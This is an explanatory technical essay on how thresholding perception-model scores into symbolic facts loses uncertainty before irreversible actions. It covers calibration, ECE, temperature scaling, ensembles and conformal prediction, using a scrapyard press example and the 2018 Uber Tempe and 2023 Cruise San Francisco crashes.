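# Carrying perceptual uncertainty into symbolic inference for irreversible decisions

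## From perception to stated facts

Many automated systems combine a learned perception model with a symbolic component. The perception model turns images, sound, sensor data or documents into labels or statements with scores. The symbolic component consists of written rules, or of a planner that searches for a sequence of actions, and it works on discrete statements such as "the container is empty". Such a statement becomes a fact when a later component treats it as true or false, so a fact in this sense can be wrong.

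Perception models give graded answers and make mistakes, while symbolic rules usually require statements that are simply true or false. The common way to convert these answers into facts is thresholding, which accepts a statement as a fact when its score exceeds a fixed value and then discards the score. Losing the score matters a good deal when the facts trigger an irreversible action, though it hardly matters in a photo archive, where someone can refile the few misfiled pictures.

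### The chain from sensor to action

The full chain runs from a sensor or document through the perception model to facts, from the facts to rules or a planner, and from there to an action. Wu and Yu (2025), in *A Neuro-Symbolic Framework for Reasoning under Perceptual Uncertainty*, built such a chain for robotic stacking on a tabletop and tried it on 10,047 simulated scenes. A camera image enters a neural network, which proposes relations such as On(o₁, o₂), meaning that one object rests on another. A planner takes the relations and chooses the next pick or place. What passes between the two is a set of pairs,

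$$\tilde{s} = \{(\phi, p_\phi)\},$$

where $\phi$ is a statement and $p_\phi$ the confidence that it is true. Most earlier systems that joined vision to symbolic reasoning, Wu and Yu argue, dropped the second member of the pair and treated perception as a yes-or-no mapping from image to statements.

The chain looks much the same when the input is text. *Uncertainty Propagation in LLM-Based Systems* (Xia, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes an office assistant built on a large language model (LLM). An employee asks whether company policy permits a certain contract term. The system retrieves policy clauses, the model drafts an answer, a verifier scores the draft, and the system either sends it or passes it to a human reviewer. Scores for single words or steps rarely fit the next decision, so systems often aggregate or threshold them first. The system can then store a weakly supported intermediate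 result or pass it to a tool as input.

### Why designers want facts

Although thresholding discards information, the case for discrete facts is strong. *Practical Verification of Decision-Making in Agent-Based Autonomous Systems* (Dennis, Fisher and colleagues, 2013) makes this case for search-and-rescue robots, satellites and cruise control. Its design places an "abstraction engine" between the sensors and the decision-making program. The control system may store a vehicle's position as exact coordinates, but the decision-making program needs only a fact stating whether the vehicle is within reasonable bounds of where it should be. Separating the decision logic from the continuous control makes the logic easier to read and to reuse in another machine. The logic can also provide the reasons for the system's choices, which investigators will want after an accident or near miss.

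Stated facts also make a system easier to check. Dennis and colleagues use model checking, which tests every possible execution of a program against a stated requirement. Facts give a finite list of cases to test, unlike continuous sensor readings. For example, a rule with three true-or-false conditions has eight possible inputs, and anyone can confirm by hand that it permits an action in exactly one of them.

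The proof, however, covers only the agent's beliefs. Ideally one would prove $\Box \neg \text{bad}$, that is, that nothing bad happens at any future moment. Dennis and colleagues instead prove $\Box B \neg \text{bad}$, where $B$ stands for what the agent believes, so that the agent never believes that something bad happens. They state that their guarantees concern the system's decisions and not its effects on the world. A machine with false beliefs could satisfy the second formula and still do damage. Guarantees for "shields", components that block any action a formal specification forbids, likewise depend on assumptions about perception, as Marra, Genevès and colleagues (2026) point out in *Challenges, Opportunities, and Misconceptions in Neurosymbolic AI*, a paper on the field that combines neural networks with explicit symbols.

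Marra and colleagues still favour keeping the symbols explicit, because a user can then trace which symbols produced a conclusion and correct a wrong one, though the trace does not explain how the neural network arrived at its symbols. Reusing a symbol also requires that it mean what its name suggests. They discuss a driving model that learned to represent pedestrians as red lights, since both require the car to stop. This confusion did no harm in the original task, but it could cause harm if the same concepts were reused in an emergency vehicle, which may cross a red light but must still stop for a pedestrian.

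### The scrapyard press

Consider a press that flattens scrap containers under one rule: crush a container only if it is empty, depressurised and free of batteries.

Each condition guards against a real hazard. OSHA, the US workplace-safety regulator, instructs operators to remove the gasoline from a scrap car before compacting it, and warns that compressed-gas cylinders can explode or become missiles after physical damage (*Guidance for the Identification and Control of Safety and Health Hazards*, 2008). Damaged lithium-ion batteries can short-circuit and catch fire, according to the EPA, the US environmental regulator. FEAD, the European waste industry's association, estimates that the EU's waste sector had around 10,900 battery fires in 2025 (Hub-4, *Battery fires cost the European waste sector more than €2.6 billion*, 2026).

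Suppose the perception model gives each of the three statements a score of 0.95, and the acceptance threshold is 0.90. All three scores exceed the threshold, so the rule receives all three statements as true. Its conditions hold, so it fires, meaning that it issues its conclusion, and the press closes.

The figure of 0.95 is an assumption, but a reasonable one. Abou Baker, Rohrschneider and Handmann (2026), in *Battery detection of XRay images using transfer learning*, trained a detector to find three types of lithium-ion battery in X-ray images. Its precision, the share of reported batteries that are real, was 93.5 percent. Its recall, the share of real batteries it reports, was 92.3 percent, so it missed roughly 83 of the 1,079 batteries in the validation images. It did worst on small cylindrical cells, which are easy to confuse with background clutter. The probability that a particular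 container is free of batteries also depends on how many containers in the yard hold them, so neither percentage is that probability.

### What the numbers mean

The probability of a fact is how likely it is to be true, on a scale from 0 to 1, given what the system has observed. If "the container is empty" has probability 0.95, then "the container is not empty" has probability 0.05.

A score is only worth reading as a probability if it has calibration, which is agreement between stated probability and observed frequency: of the statements given 0.9, nine in ten are true. Gopalan and Hu (2025), in *Calibration through the Lens of Indistinguishability*, use rain as their example. On the days when a calibrated forecaster predicts a 60 percent chance of rain, it rains 60 percent of the time. In symbols,

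$$\mathbb{E}[\,y \mid p(x) = v\,] = v,$$

where $p(x)$ is the probability stated for input $x$, and $y$ is 1 if the statement is true and 0 if it is false. Someone who has nothing but a calibrated forecast can set an acceptance threshold directly from the costs of the two possible mistakes, which is why the property matters for decisions.

A calibrated model can still be unable to tell one case from another. If 95 percent of the containers in a yard contain no battery, a model that outputs 0.95 for every container is perfectly calibrated but cannot distinguish between them. Calibration is also an average over a population, as Gopalan and Hu stress, so a model can be calibrated overall but badly off for a small group, such as an old type of gas cylinder that turns up twice a year. Many models are not calibrated even on average. Lane (2025), in *A comprehensive review of classifier probability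 calibration metrics*, notes that stated confidence often fails to match accuracy, and that this matters particularly when someone combines the outputs of several systems. The problem is therefore relevant to the press rule, which combines three outputs.

Two statements or errors are dependent when learning about one changes the probability of the other. For example, dirt on a scanner window can spoil the readings for both "empty" and "free of batteries". Multiplying the probabilities of two statements gives the probability that both are true only if the statements are independent, meaning not dependent in this way. With the numbers Marra and colleagues use, independent events with probabilities 0.7 and 0.2 both occur with probability 0.14. They describe independence as a modelling choice, so whoever makes that choice should have a reason for it.

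Treating a perception model's outputs as independent can give combinations of facts the wrong probability. Van Krieken and colleagues (2024), in *On the Independence Assumption in Neurosymbolic Learning*, describe models that output one probability for a red light and another for a green light, as though the two were independent given the image. If each light has a probability of one half, multiplying them gives a probability of one quarter that both are on. They argue that the assumption also biases training towards overly definite answers. *Independence Is Not an Issue in Neurosymbolic AI* (2025) disputes this, attributing the bias to a non-standard training objective that omits negative examples. That dispute is about training, and one quarter is the wrong probability for red and green showing together however it is resolved.

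Types of uncertainty also differ in what would reduce them. Researchers usually separate noise in the data (aleatoric uncertainty) from the model's lack of knowledge (epistemic uncertainty). According to *JUCAL* (2026), a paper on calibrating classifiers, more training examples of the same kind reduce epistemic uncertainty but not aleatoric uncertainty. For example, a thick steel casing that casts the same X-ray shadow with or without a battery inside causes aleatoric uncertainty, while a container of a make that never appeared in the training images causes epistemic uncertainty.

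The boundary between aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty is not fixed. Adding a weighing scale to the scanner may make the steel casing unambiguous, because, as *JUCAL* points out, measuring another feature can reduce uncertainty that looked irreducible. *Uncertainty in Physics and AI* (2026) makes the split depend on the chosen class of models for much the same reason. The definitions also conflict. *Position: Uncertainty Quantification Needs Reassessment for Large-language Model Agents* (2025) considers a belief divided between two opposite models of the world. Its epistemic uncertainty is as high as possible when measured as disagreement, but lower when measured by how many models remain possible, since only two are left. *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* (2024) proposes replacing the distinction altogether. For someone running a press, the distinction is probably still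 useful for deciding whether more training images or another sensor would help.

An irreversible action is one whose effects nobody can undo, or can undo only at a cost far above that of waiting. Crushing a gas cylinder is irreversible, unlike setting it aside. *Revisable by Design* (2026), which deals with AI agents built on language models, similarly counts an action as irreversible if compensating for it is impossible or prohibitively costly. It also distinguishes an agent's beliefs, which a system can always roll back, from the agent's changes to the world, which it can roll back only sometimes. Withdrawing the fact "free of batteries" a second after the press closes would not undo the crushing.

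Undo buttons make it harder to see which actions in software are irreversible. Waghmare and Sufi (2026), in *Can You Undo It?*, set three requirements for exact restoration. The system must have recorded the earlier state in full, the actor must already have the authority to write it back, and no outsider can have seen, received or acted on the changed state. A public message fails the third requirement even if its author deletes it, because people may have read it. Restoring a file from a saved copy can meet all three and still wipe out a colleague's later edits. *Designing for Doubt* (2026) notes that a user can spot and discard a chatbot's wrong answer, whereas an agent with access to tools may already have acted on the same mistake.

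### What the press should have done

The rule needs all three statements to be true at once, so the probability that matters is that of the conjunction. If the three are independent, it is

$$0.95 \times 0.95 \times 0.95 \approx 0.857.$$

About one container in seven with these scores is unsafe to crush. No individual score gives any hint of that.

Without the assumption of independence, three scores of 0.95 show only that the probability of all three facts holding is between 0.85 and 0.95. Suppose a calibrated model gives each of 1,000 containers a score of 0.95 for being empty, for being depressurized and for containing no battery. Fifty of them are not empty, fifty are still under pressure and fifty contain a battery. If no container has more than one fault, 150 are unsafe and the conjunction has probability 0.85. If the same fifty containers have all three faults, only those fifty are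 unsafe and the probability is 0.95. Independence would give about 143 unsafe containers and a probability of about 0.857, close to the lower bound.

Whether any of these figures is good enough depends on what mistakes cost:

| Action | Container is safe | Container is unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Crush | 0 | 100 |
| Hold for hand inspection | 2 | 2 |

Only the ratio of the losses matters, so their units are arbitrary. With these losses, crushing is the better choice only if the probability that the container is safe is at least about 0.98. The estimate that assumes independence, 0.857, is well below that, and so is 0.95, the highest probability that any pattern of dependence allows. The yard should therefore hold the container however the three statements depend on each other, but the thresholded system crushes it.

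Symbolic AI faced a version of this problem long before neural networks supplied its facts. In *The Future Is Neuro-Symbolic*, Belle and Marcus (2026) list the difficulty of asserting that anything is categorically true among the early obstacles to logic-based AI. Three approaches to reasoning without that certainty are in use today. Bayesian methods start with a probability for each statement and update it with each report, according to how much more probable the report is if the statement is true than if it is false. Dempster-Shafer theory assigns weights to sets of possibilities, so if a sensor cannot tell a full container from an empty one, the weight can be assigned to the pair. Probabilistic logic attaches probabilities to facts or rules and computes the probability of each conclusion. In DeepProbLog, a probabilistic logic language, a neural network supplies the probabilities of the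 facts.

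## How uncertainty is lost or distorted when outputs become facts

The scrapyard press closed because a threshold had discarded three scores. A system can also lose the runner-up labels, the connections between statements or an object's past positions, or it can keep a number but misread what it measures. Such losses are hard to repair later. Xia and colleagues note that human oversight further along cannot restore an uncertainty signal lost at the interface between two components.

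### The degree, and how the loss grows with the rule

Statements scored 0.91 and 0.999 both pass a threshold of 0.90, and once they are stored as facts without their scores, they look equally certain. If the scores are calibrated, statements scored 0.91 are false nine times in a hundred and those scored 0.999 once in a thousand. Nobody can tell afterwards which kind a conclusion rests on, or whether the statement behind it would pass a stricter threshold. Yet the same fact may be used to justify several actions, some of which require more certainty than others. A score of 0.91 that a container is empty may be good enough for moving it to another row, but not for crushing it.

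Uncertainty is also lost below the threshold. Many rule systems treat a statement as false if they cannot prove it. Suppose the scanner software records "battery present" only when the score exceeds 0.50, and the press rule treats any container without that record as free of batteries. A container with a 0.40 chance of holding a battery then reaches the press with the same facts as one with a 0.01 chance.

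In Wu and Yu's stacking system, the choice of threshold strongly affected the F1 score, which combines precision and recall in one number between 0 and 1. The score was 0.68 when each type of relation had its own threshold, but only 0.28 with one fixed threshold for all. The separate thresholds were 0.5 for "on" and 0.3 for relations such as "clear", which means that nothing rests on the object. A threshold of 0.3 may give a good F1 score, but a statement with probability 0.3 is more likely false than true, so it is a poor basis for action. Their planner therefore used a stricter threshold of about 0.7. Because each statement kept its confidence value, the planner could look closer or push an obstacle aside before acting when that value was too low. This raised success rates by 4.7 to 10 percent in simulation.

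The loss grows with the number of conditions in a rule. Suppose a rule for an irreversible action has ten independent conditions, each with a calibrated probability of 0.95. All ten pass a threshold of 0.90, so the rule fires. The probability that all ten are true is

$$0.95^{10} \approx 0.60,$$

so the rule fires wrongly about two times in five.

| Conditions in the rule | All true, if independent at 0.95 each | Lowest possible at 0.95 each, whatever the dependence | All true, if independent at just over 0.90 each |
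|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.90 |
| 3 | 0.86 | 0.85 | 0.73 |
| 5 | 0.77 | 0.75 | 0.59 |
| 10 | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.35 |
| 20 | 0.36 | 0.00 | 0.12 |

The thresholded rule outputs "true" in every row. With fourteen or more independent conditions, each at probability 0.95, that output is more likely wrong than right. A threshold chosen for single statements therefore gives little assurance about a rule that combines them. For the conjunction of ten independent facts to reach 0.98, roughly the level the press needed, each fact would need a probability of about 0.998. Removing conditions from the rule would not solve the problem, because the hazards they describe exist whether or not the rule mentions them.

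A score loses information about the evidence even before thresholding. A score of 0.5 can mean that there is plenty of evidence, evenly balanced, or that there is hardly any. Xia and colleagues mention probability intervals and sets of probability distributions as richer forms that preserve differences a single number would lose.

### Alternatives, connections and unknown objects

A classifier usually scores every label on its list, but many systems pass on only the label with the highest score, which is not enough to work out how bad the likely mistakes are. Suppose the scanner gives an object 0.45 for "empty drum", 0.30 for "gas cylinder" and 0.25 for "fire extinguisher". The system records the fact "empty drum", so a rule against crushing pressurised objects is not triggered, even though the probability that the object is a cylinder or an extinguisher, and so probably pressurised, is 0.55.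 If the model had divided that 0.55 between a bucket and a length of pipe, the fact would have been the same, but a wrong label would have done no harm.

Labeling each statement separately discards the connections between statements. In Wu and Yu's scenes, On(o₁, o₂) and Clear(o₂) exclude each other, because an object with another on top of it is not clear. Suppose their probabilities are 0.6 and 0.4. These probabilities are consistent, but a system that applies separate thresholds of 0.5 and 0.3 will accept both statements and give the planner an impossible scene. Wu and Yu handle such exclusions, along with implications and correlations, with a Markov random field, which models the joint probability of linked statements.

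Correlated errors, unlike an impossible scene, leave nothing for a programmer to detect. As with the three press conditions, the probability that all the facts hold depends on how often their errors coincide, which a list of accepted facts doesn't record. The list also doesn't show whether two facts rest on the same observation, so that observation can be counted twice.

A fixed list of labels causes a different problem when an object belongs to none of them. Many classifiers end in a softmax, a formula that converts raw outputs $z_1, \dots, z_k$ into positive numbers that sum to one:

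$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_{j=1}^{k} e^{z_j}}.$$

The softmax sums only over the labels on the list. If these are "drum", "cylinder" and "car part", it divides all the probability among those three, even when the object is a hydrogen tank of an unfamiliar shape. The result also depends only on the differences between the raw outputs, so outputs of 2, 0 and 0 give the top label the same probability, 0.79, as outputs of 12, 10 and 10. If a low overall level was the only sign that the object resembled nothing in the training data, the softmax removes that sign. Once the output has become the fact "drum", nobody can tell from it whether the object fitted any label well.

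Designers can add an "other" label, but it helps only if later components treat unidentified objects with caution. A test vehicle that killed a pedestrian in 2018 treated such objects as stationary.

### Scores that measure something else

Some scores are kept when outputs become facts but don't measure the probability that the attached fact is true. Wu and Yu's object detector, for example, produces an "objectness" score for each candidate region. Such a score normally rates how likely the region is to contain any object, so it shouldn't be read as the probability that the object is a gas cylinder.

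Text systems can make the same mistake. In an example from Xia and colleagues, an employee asks whether she can approve a laptop-purchase exception for a contractor. The system retrieves passages on employee spending thresholds, which barely cover exceptions for contractors. A language model could still assign high confidence to the answer it drafts from them. That confidence would apply to the draft and wouldn't measure whether the retrieved policy settles her case, which is what she needs to know.

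Even a score for the right statement may be badly calibrated, and the error compounds when a rule combines many statements. If statements scored at 0.95 are true only 85 percent of the time, the probability that ten independent ones are all true is 0.20, not the 0.60 their scores imply.

### Tempe, 2018: losing an object's history

Software that tracks moving objects has to determine whether each new detection is an object it has already detected. If it ties an object's record to the object's label, a change of label starts a new record. The software then stops using the earlier positions for prediction and has to calculate the object's speed and direction again from scratch.

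One example is a crash in Tempe, Arizona, on the night of 18 March 2018. A Volvo SUV that Uber's Advanced Technologies Group had converted into a self-driving test vehicle struck and killed a woman pushing a bicycle across the road. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) published its investigation in 2019 as *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian*.

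Uber's software labelled each object as a vehicle, a pedestrian, a bicyclist or "other". It then predicted the object's path from its earlier positions and the usual goal of that type of object. A vehicle in a traffic lane, for instance, usually continues along the lane. Whenever the label changed, the software stopped using the earlier positions. It assigned no goal to objects labelled "other", so it predicted they would stay where they were.

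| Seconds before impact | Label | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Other | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the lane to the SUV's left |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Vehicle and other, alternating | Along the left lane and stationary, alternating |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the left lane |
| 1.5 | Other | Stationary, partly in the SUV's lane |
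| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the SUV's lane |

At 1.5 seconds before impact, the software planned to steer around an object it had classified as stationary. By 1.2 seconds, the pedestrian was fully in the SUV's path and it no longer had room to steer around her. The software then held back braking for one second, a delay Uber had added because it was concerned about false alarms. After that it planned only a gradual slowdown, because it was designed not to brake hard when braking could only make a collision less severe. The SUV hit her at 39 mph.

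The NTSB gives three reasons why the software mispredicted her path: it never labelled her as a pedestrian, its design made no allowance for people crossing outside a crosswalk, and it ignored the history of objects whose label had changed.

It is a smaller part of why she died. According to the NTSB, the probable cause was that the operator in the driver's seat failed to monitor the road and the system because her phone distracted her. The operator was streaming a television show, and an attentive one would have had two to four seconds to react. The NTSB also blames Uber's poor risk assessment, its weak oversight of operators and its failure to guard against their growing complacency, all of which it traces to an inadequate safety culture. The pedestrian's drug impairment, her crossing outside a crosswalk and Arizona's insufficient oversight of testing also contributed. Uber had also switched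 off Volvo's emergency braking, which avoided the collision in 17 of 20 variations in Volvo's simulations.

We can only infer whether graded labels would have saved her. The NTSB's timeline gives labels without scores, so it does not show how close "pedestrian" came to being the top label. Uber later changed its software to keep an object's earlier positions when its label changes. In Uber's simulation of the crash, the new version began braking more than four seconds before the original moment of impact and avoided the collision. But the new version also classified the woman as a pedestrian and allowed for crossings outside a crosswalk, so the simulation does not isolate the effect of keeping her earlier positions.

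However Uber's software labelled her, her successive positions led across the left lane towards the SUV's lane. Software that kept those positions would have had evidence that she was moving sideways during the seconds when Uber's predicted she would either stay still or travel along the lane.

### San Francisco, 2023: a wrong impact type

On 2 October 2023, a human driver in a Nissan hit a pedestrian in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a driverless car belonging to Cruise. The Cruise car hit her, stopped for less than a tenth of a second, then drove about 20 feet with her underneath.

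Much of what is publicly known about the crash comes from a filing by Cruise (2024) with California's utilities regulator, which contains an investigation the company commissioned. The law firm Quinn Emanuel wrote the main report, and the engineering firm Exponent wrote a technical root cause analysis, published with redactions. Koopman (2024), who used both documents to examine the crash, says much of the law firm's report is about who knew what and who told whom. The filing is a less independent source than a federal investigation. Smith (2024) points out that Quinn Emanuel's clients included both Cruise and GM, and Exponent worked from information that Cruise supplied.

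Exponent traces the dragging to a mistake about where the car had been hit. Just before the impact, the laser sensors that supported collision detection had only the woman's raised leg in view, bent out towards the neighbouring lane. The software therefore recorded her position incorrectly and registered a side impact, although she was in front of the car. Because a side impact led to a milder response, the car set off to pull over, reaching 7.7 mph, instead of making an emergency stop and staying put.

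A map error contributed. The car had already stopped in the outermost lane, where the pull-over was supposed to take it, but the map mislabelled the edge of that lane, so the software did not accept the spot as a stopping place. The car therefore acted on false facts about both the impact and the road.

Unlike in Tempe, changing labels played no part in the pull-over. The software lost track of the woman's classification several times after the Nissan hit her, but when responding to a collision it treated everything that was not a vehicle as a pedestrian, so a missing or wrong label made no difference. The coarse category helped here because it led the software to treat all doubtful cases cautiously.

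Exponent established that the vehicle pulled over because its software misclassified the type of impact. The claim that a graded estimate of the impact type would have prevented the pull-over is an inference. The redactions remove much of the detail on how the software determined the type, so outsiders can hardly judge whether it had a usable probability to pass on. If the software assigned high confidence to the wrong position, it might also have assigned a high probability to the wrong impact type.

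But the car had other evidence it could have used. A camera on its left side showed her feet and lower legs from the collision until the final stop. The software briefly detected her legs but did not classify or track them. The car finally stopped because of a mismatch between its wheel speeds, which it handled as a fault. Exponent judged that an alert human driver would have noticed the impact and would not have driven on without finding out what had happened.

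The first collision had other causes. Exponent attributes it to the Nissan throwing the woman into the Cruise car's path, and adds that the Cruise car's failure to anticipate this contributed. It calculated that the car would have had to start braking at least 0.78 seconds before contact to avoid her completely, which was about when she landed in its lane. NHTSA, the US road-safety regulator, records that Cruise filed a recall in November 2023 covering software in 950 vehicles. Cruise's stated reason was that a car might try to pull over after a collision when it should stay still, for instance if a pedestrian was low on the ground in front of it.

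### When plain facts are good enough

Cruise's coarse category worked because every error it allowed led to the more careful response. Plain facts are also acceptable if someone can easily undo the action, as in the photo archive. For an irreversible action, the case for plain facts depends on speed, ease of checking and how close the scores are to 0 or 1.

Thresholding can make inference much faster. Ten uncertain facts allow 2¹⁰ = 1,024 combinations of true and false, and twenty allow more than a million, but thresholding leaves only one to consider. Probabilistic methods can avoid listing every combination, but they still take more work than a lookup. Wu and Yu report planning times of 10 to 15 milliseconds using symbols that carried confidence scores, compared with more than 100 milliseconds for planners that represented uncertainty over raw images. This result supports planning with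 symbols but gives no reason to discard the scores.

Discrete records also help investigators. The NTSB could reconstruct the Tempe prediction step by step because the software had logged a label and a predicted path at each stage. Logging the scores as well would have shown how uncertain each label was.

The strongest case for plain facts is that rounding a probability of 0.9999 up to 1 changes very little. If each of $n$ facts is false with probability at most $\varepsilon$, then

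$$P(\text{at least one is false}) \le n\varepsilon,$$

however the facts depend on each other. Ten facts at 0.9999 are all true with probability at least 0.999. If the press can accept a 0.02 chance of an unsafe container, a ten-condition rule could therefore run on plain facts as long as each fact were false no more than 0.002 of the time.

Showing with 95 percent confidence that a perception model's error rate is below 0.002 takes about 1,500 independent test cases, even if the model makes no errors on them. The test cases must also resemble the inputs the system will receive in use, because the model can give even an unfamiliar object a score close to 1.

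Where the scores are less extreme, the system can still make a yes-or-no decision, as long as it keeps the scores until the action and its consequences are known. For example, a threshold of 0.90 allows the action if it is applied separately to each of the ten facts, which score 0.95 each, but blocks the action if it is applied to their joint probability of 0.60.

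## Getting usable probabilities from the perception model

Keeping the perception model's score until the decision helps only if later components can use it as a probability. Even an untrained network's softmax outputs are positive and sum to one, so these properties don't show that the outputs are calibrated.

### Why trained networks are overconfident

The usual training loss for a classifier is $-\log p$, where $p$ is the probability the network assigns to the correct label. Once a network labels nearly all its training images correctly, higher confidence still lowers the loss. Raising $p$ from 0.90 to 0.99 on an image cuts its loss from 0.105 to 0.010. The network makes too few errors on the training images for the loss to penalise the extra confidence much, but it will make errors on new images.

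Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017) drew the field's attention to overconfidence in modern neural networks in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*. In 2005, Niculescu-Mizil and Caruana had found that neural networks typically gave well-calibrated probabilities on two-class tasks. Guo and colleagues compared a five-layer network with a larger 110-layer one on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes. The small network's average confidence closely matched its accuracy, while the large network was more accurate but far too confident. Calibration got worse as networks became deeper or wider and as penalties on large weights became weaker, though they do not claim that these changes caused it. Berta, Braun and colleagues (2026) report in *V-ECE* that later architectures have only partly corrected the overconfidence.

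### Expected calibration error

The usual measure of miscalibration is expected calibration error (ECE). Engineers take labelled test cases, sort them by score into $M$ groups known as bins, and compare the average score in each bin with the share of statements that were true:

$$\mathrm{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{n_m}{n}\,\left|\bar{y}_m - \bar{p}_m\right|.$$

Here $n_m$ of the $n$ cases fall into bin $m$, $\bar{p}_m$ is their average score and $\bar{y}_m$ the share that were true. Suppose the scrapyard scanner scores "free of batteries" for 1,000 containers, which workers then open by hand:

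| Score | Containers | Average score | Share true | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 to 0.80 | 200 | 0.65 | 0.75 | 0.10 |
| 0.80 to 0.90 | 300 | 0.85 | 0.80 | 0.05 |
| 0.90 to 1.00 | 500 | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.05 |

The ECE is $0.2 \times 0.10 + 0.3 \times 0.05 + 0.5 \times 0.05 = 0.06$. Merging the two lower bins gives 0.03, and a single bin gives 0.02, because scores that are too low cancel scores that are too high.

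Very narrow bins, by contrast, inflate the ECE. If a perfectly calibrated model scores every container close to 0.90 and each container has its own bin, the gap is about 0.10 when the statement is true and 0.90 when it is false. The ECE then averages about $0.9 \times 0.10 + 0.1 \times 0.90 = 0.18$ instead of 0.

*V-ECE* estimates calibration error without bins. It fits a correction to one part of the test data, then measures how much the correction improves predictions on the rest. On average, this estimate never exceeds the true error, so it can miss a fault that the correction fails to find. Some weakness of this kind is unavoidable, because no method can reliably estimate a squared version of ECE without assumptions about the data (*A Ranking Approach for Measuring Calibration*, 2026).

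ECE also doesn't distinguish scores that are too low from scores that are too high. For high-risk uses, Guo and colleagues suggest looking at the largest gap in any bin. In the table, the largest gap is in the lowest bin, where the scores are too low and the press would only hold too many containers. The smaller gap in the top bin gets batteries crushed, because claims scored 0.95 are true only nine times in ten.

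Many published ECE figures cover only the highest-scoring label. In *CalArena*, Berta, Holzmüller and colleagues (2026) distinguish calibration on that label from full calibration, a stronger property that applies to the whole distribution. The press needs full calibration because the probability that matters may belong to a lower-scoring label, such as "gas cylinder" at 0.30 when "empty drum" is at 0.45.

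### Temperature scaling

The simplest repair divides all the raw outputs by one number $T$, the temperature, before the softmax:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}.$$

For raw outputs of 2, 0 and 0, a temperature of 2 lowers the top label's probability from 0.79 to 0.58. Engineers choose $T$ by running the finished network on labelled images it did not see in training and picking the value that gives the lowest loss. Cox used a similar parameter in 1958 to test whether probabilities were calibrated. Guo and colleagues found that temperature scaling cut the ECE of their 110-layer network on CIFAR-100 from 16.53 to 1.26 percent.

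Temperature scaling guarantees only that the order of the labels, and therefore accuracy, stays the same. Engineers have to test whether the new probabilities match the observed frequencies. A single temperature cannot correct the scanner's scores in the table, because it moves all scores above 0.50 in the same direction, while the scanner's low scores should rise and its high ones should fall. Platt scaling, an older method for two-class problems, adds an offset $b$ and computes $1/(1+e^{-(az+b)})$. With $a = 0.47$ and $b = 0.81$, it would turn 0.65, 0.85 and 0.95 into about 0.75, 0.84 and 0.90, close to the shares in the table. *CalArena* compared dozens of such corrections in nearly 2,000 experiments and found that smooth ones beat those that use bins.

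Fitting the temperature on a small calibration set can make the network more overconfident. *The Well-Tempered Classifier* (Mattei and Loureiro, 2026) proves that if the network makes no errors on the set, the best-fitting temperature is zero, which gives every top label a probability of 1. This could easily happen in the yard, since a classifier with a 1 percent error rate has a 37 percent chance of making no errors on 100 scans. Requiring $T \geq 1$ prevents the added confidence but doesn't correct any existing overconfidence.

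### Ensembles

Engineers can also train several networks on the same task from different random starting points and average their probabilities. If three networks give "free of batteries" 0.99, 0.97 and 0.62, the average is 0.86, and their disagreement suggests epistemic uncertainty that a single network's score would not show. An ensemble like this needs no extra labelled data, but it multiplies the computation needed for training and use. Evidential deep learning, which draws on Dempster-Shafer theory, instead trains one network to output a measure of its evidence directly.

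Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues (2025) ran the most thorough test on realistic changes in *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?*. They trained 420 models on eight tasks and tested them on images from sources such as other hospitals' scanners and other regions. Ensembles improved calibration on both familiar and changed images, and worked best when each member's probabilities were corrected separately before averaging. Improving calibration on changed images often worsened it on familiar ones.

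No theorem guarantees these results. Roschewitz and colleagues cite earlier studies in which ensembles were no better calibrated than their members. Networks that share training data can also make the same errors where that data has gaps. If the data includes no hydrogen tanks, every network may classify one as a drum.

### Conformal prediction sets

Conformal prediction returns a set of labels instead of a single label, with a guarantee on how often the set contains the right one. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (Lin, Lan and colleagues, 2026) calls such guarantees distribution-free because they do not assume that the data follow any particular distribution. The guarantee holds even if the network is badly calibrated.

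The procedure needs $n$ labelled examples from outside the training set and a tolerated miss rate $\alpha$. For each example, engineers compute $s = 1 - p$, where $p$ is the probability that the network gave the correct label. They sort these values and take the $k$-th smallest as a cutoff $q$, with

$$k = \lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha) \rceil.$$

For a new object, the set contains every label with $1 - p \leq q$. With 99 examples and $\alpha = 0.05$, $k$ is 95. If the 95th value is 0.80, the set keeps every label with a probability of at least 0.20. The object with 0.45 for "empty drum", 0.30 for "gas cylinder" and 0.25 for "fire extinguisher" gets all three labels, so a rule against crushing pressurised objects can block the press.

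The guarantee assumes that the new object and the examples come from the same source, in no special order. The new object's value $s$ is then equally likely to have any of the $n+1$ ranks, so the chance that it is among the $k$ lowest is at least $k/(n+1)$, which is at least $1-\alpha$.

The 95 percent guarantee is an average over all objects, but the yard crushes only some of them. Suppose it crushes an object only when the set has a single, harmless label, and leaves sets with several labels to a person, as some robots do by asking for help. Suppose also that, of 1,000 objects, 600 have sets with several labels, each set including the right one, and 400 have sets with a single label. Coverage of 95 percent allows 50 misses, and all 50 could be among the 400. The label would then be wrong for one in eight of the single-label objects, even though the guarantee holds exactly.

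Average coverage can also hide failures on a whole class. If 1 percent of objects are gas cylinders, the sets can miss every one of them and still reach 99 percent coverage. Engineers can give each class its own guarantee by computing a separate cutoff for each true label, but for a miss rate of $\alpha$ they then need at least $1/\alpha - 1$ examples of the class, which is 49 when $\alpha = 0.02$. Collecting that many examples of an old type of cylinder that turns up twice a year would take nearly 25 years. The sets also cannot include a label that is missing from the network's list.

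### Rare cases and changed conditions

A low ECE can hide the same problem. Suppose a model gives each of 10,000 containers a 0.99 probability of being safe, and 100 of them are unsafe. The ECE is zero, but if the 100 unsafe containers are all of one make, 0.99 is wrong for every container of that make. With the losses from the press example, a probability of 0.99 is high enough to justify crushing a container, and crushing all 10,000 results in a loss of 10,000 units. Holding only that make for inspection would reduce the loss to 200.

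The yard would discover this only by testing each dangerous make separately, with enough examples of each. If a test on 100 containers of one make finds no errors, the error rate for that make could still be almost 3 percent, at 95 percent confidence.

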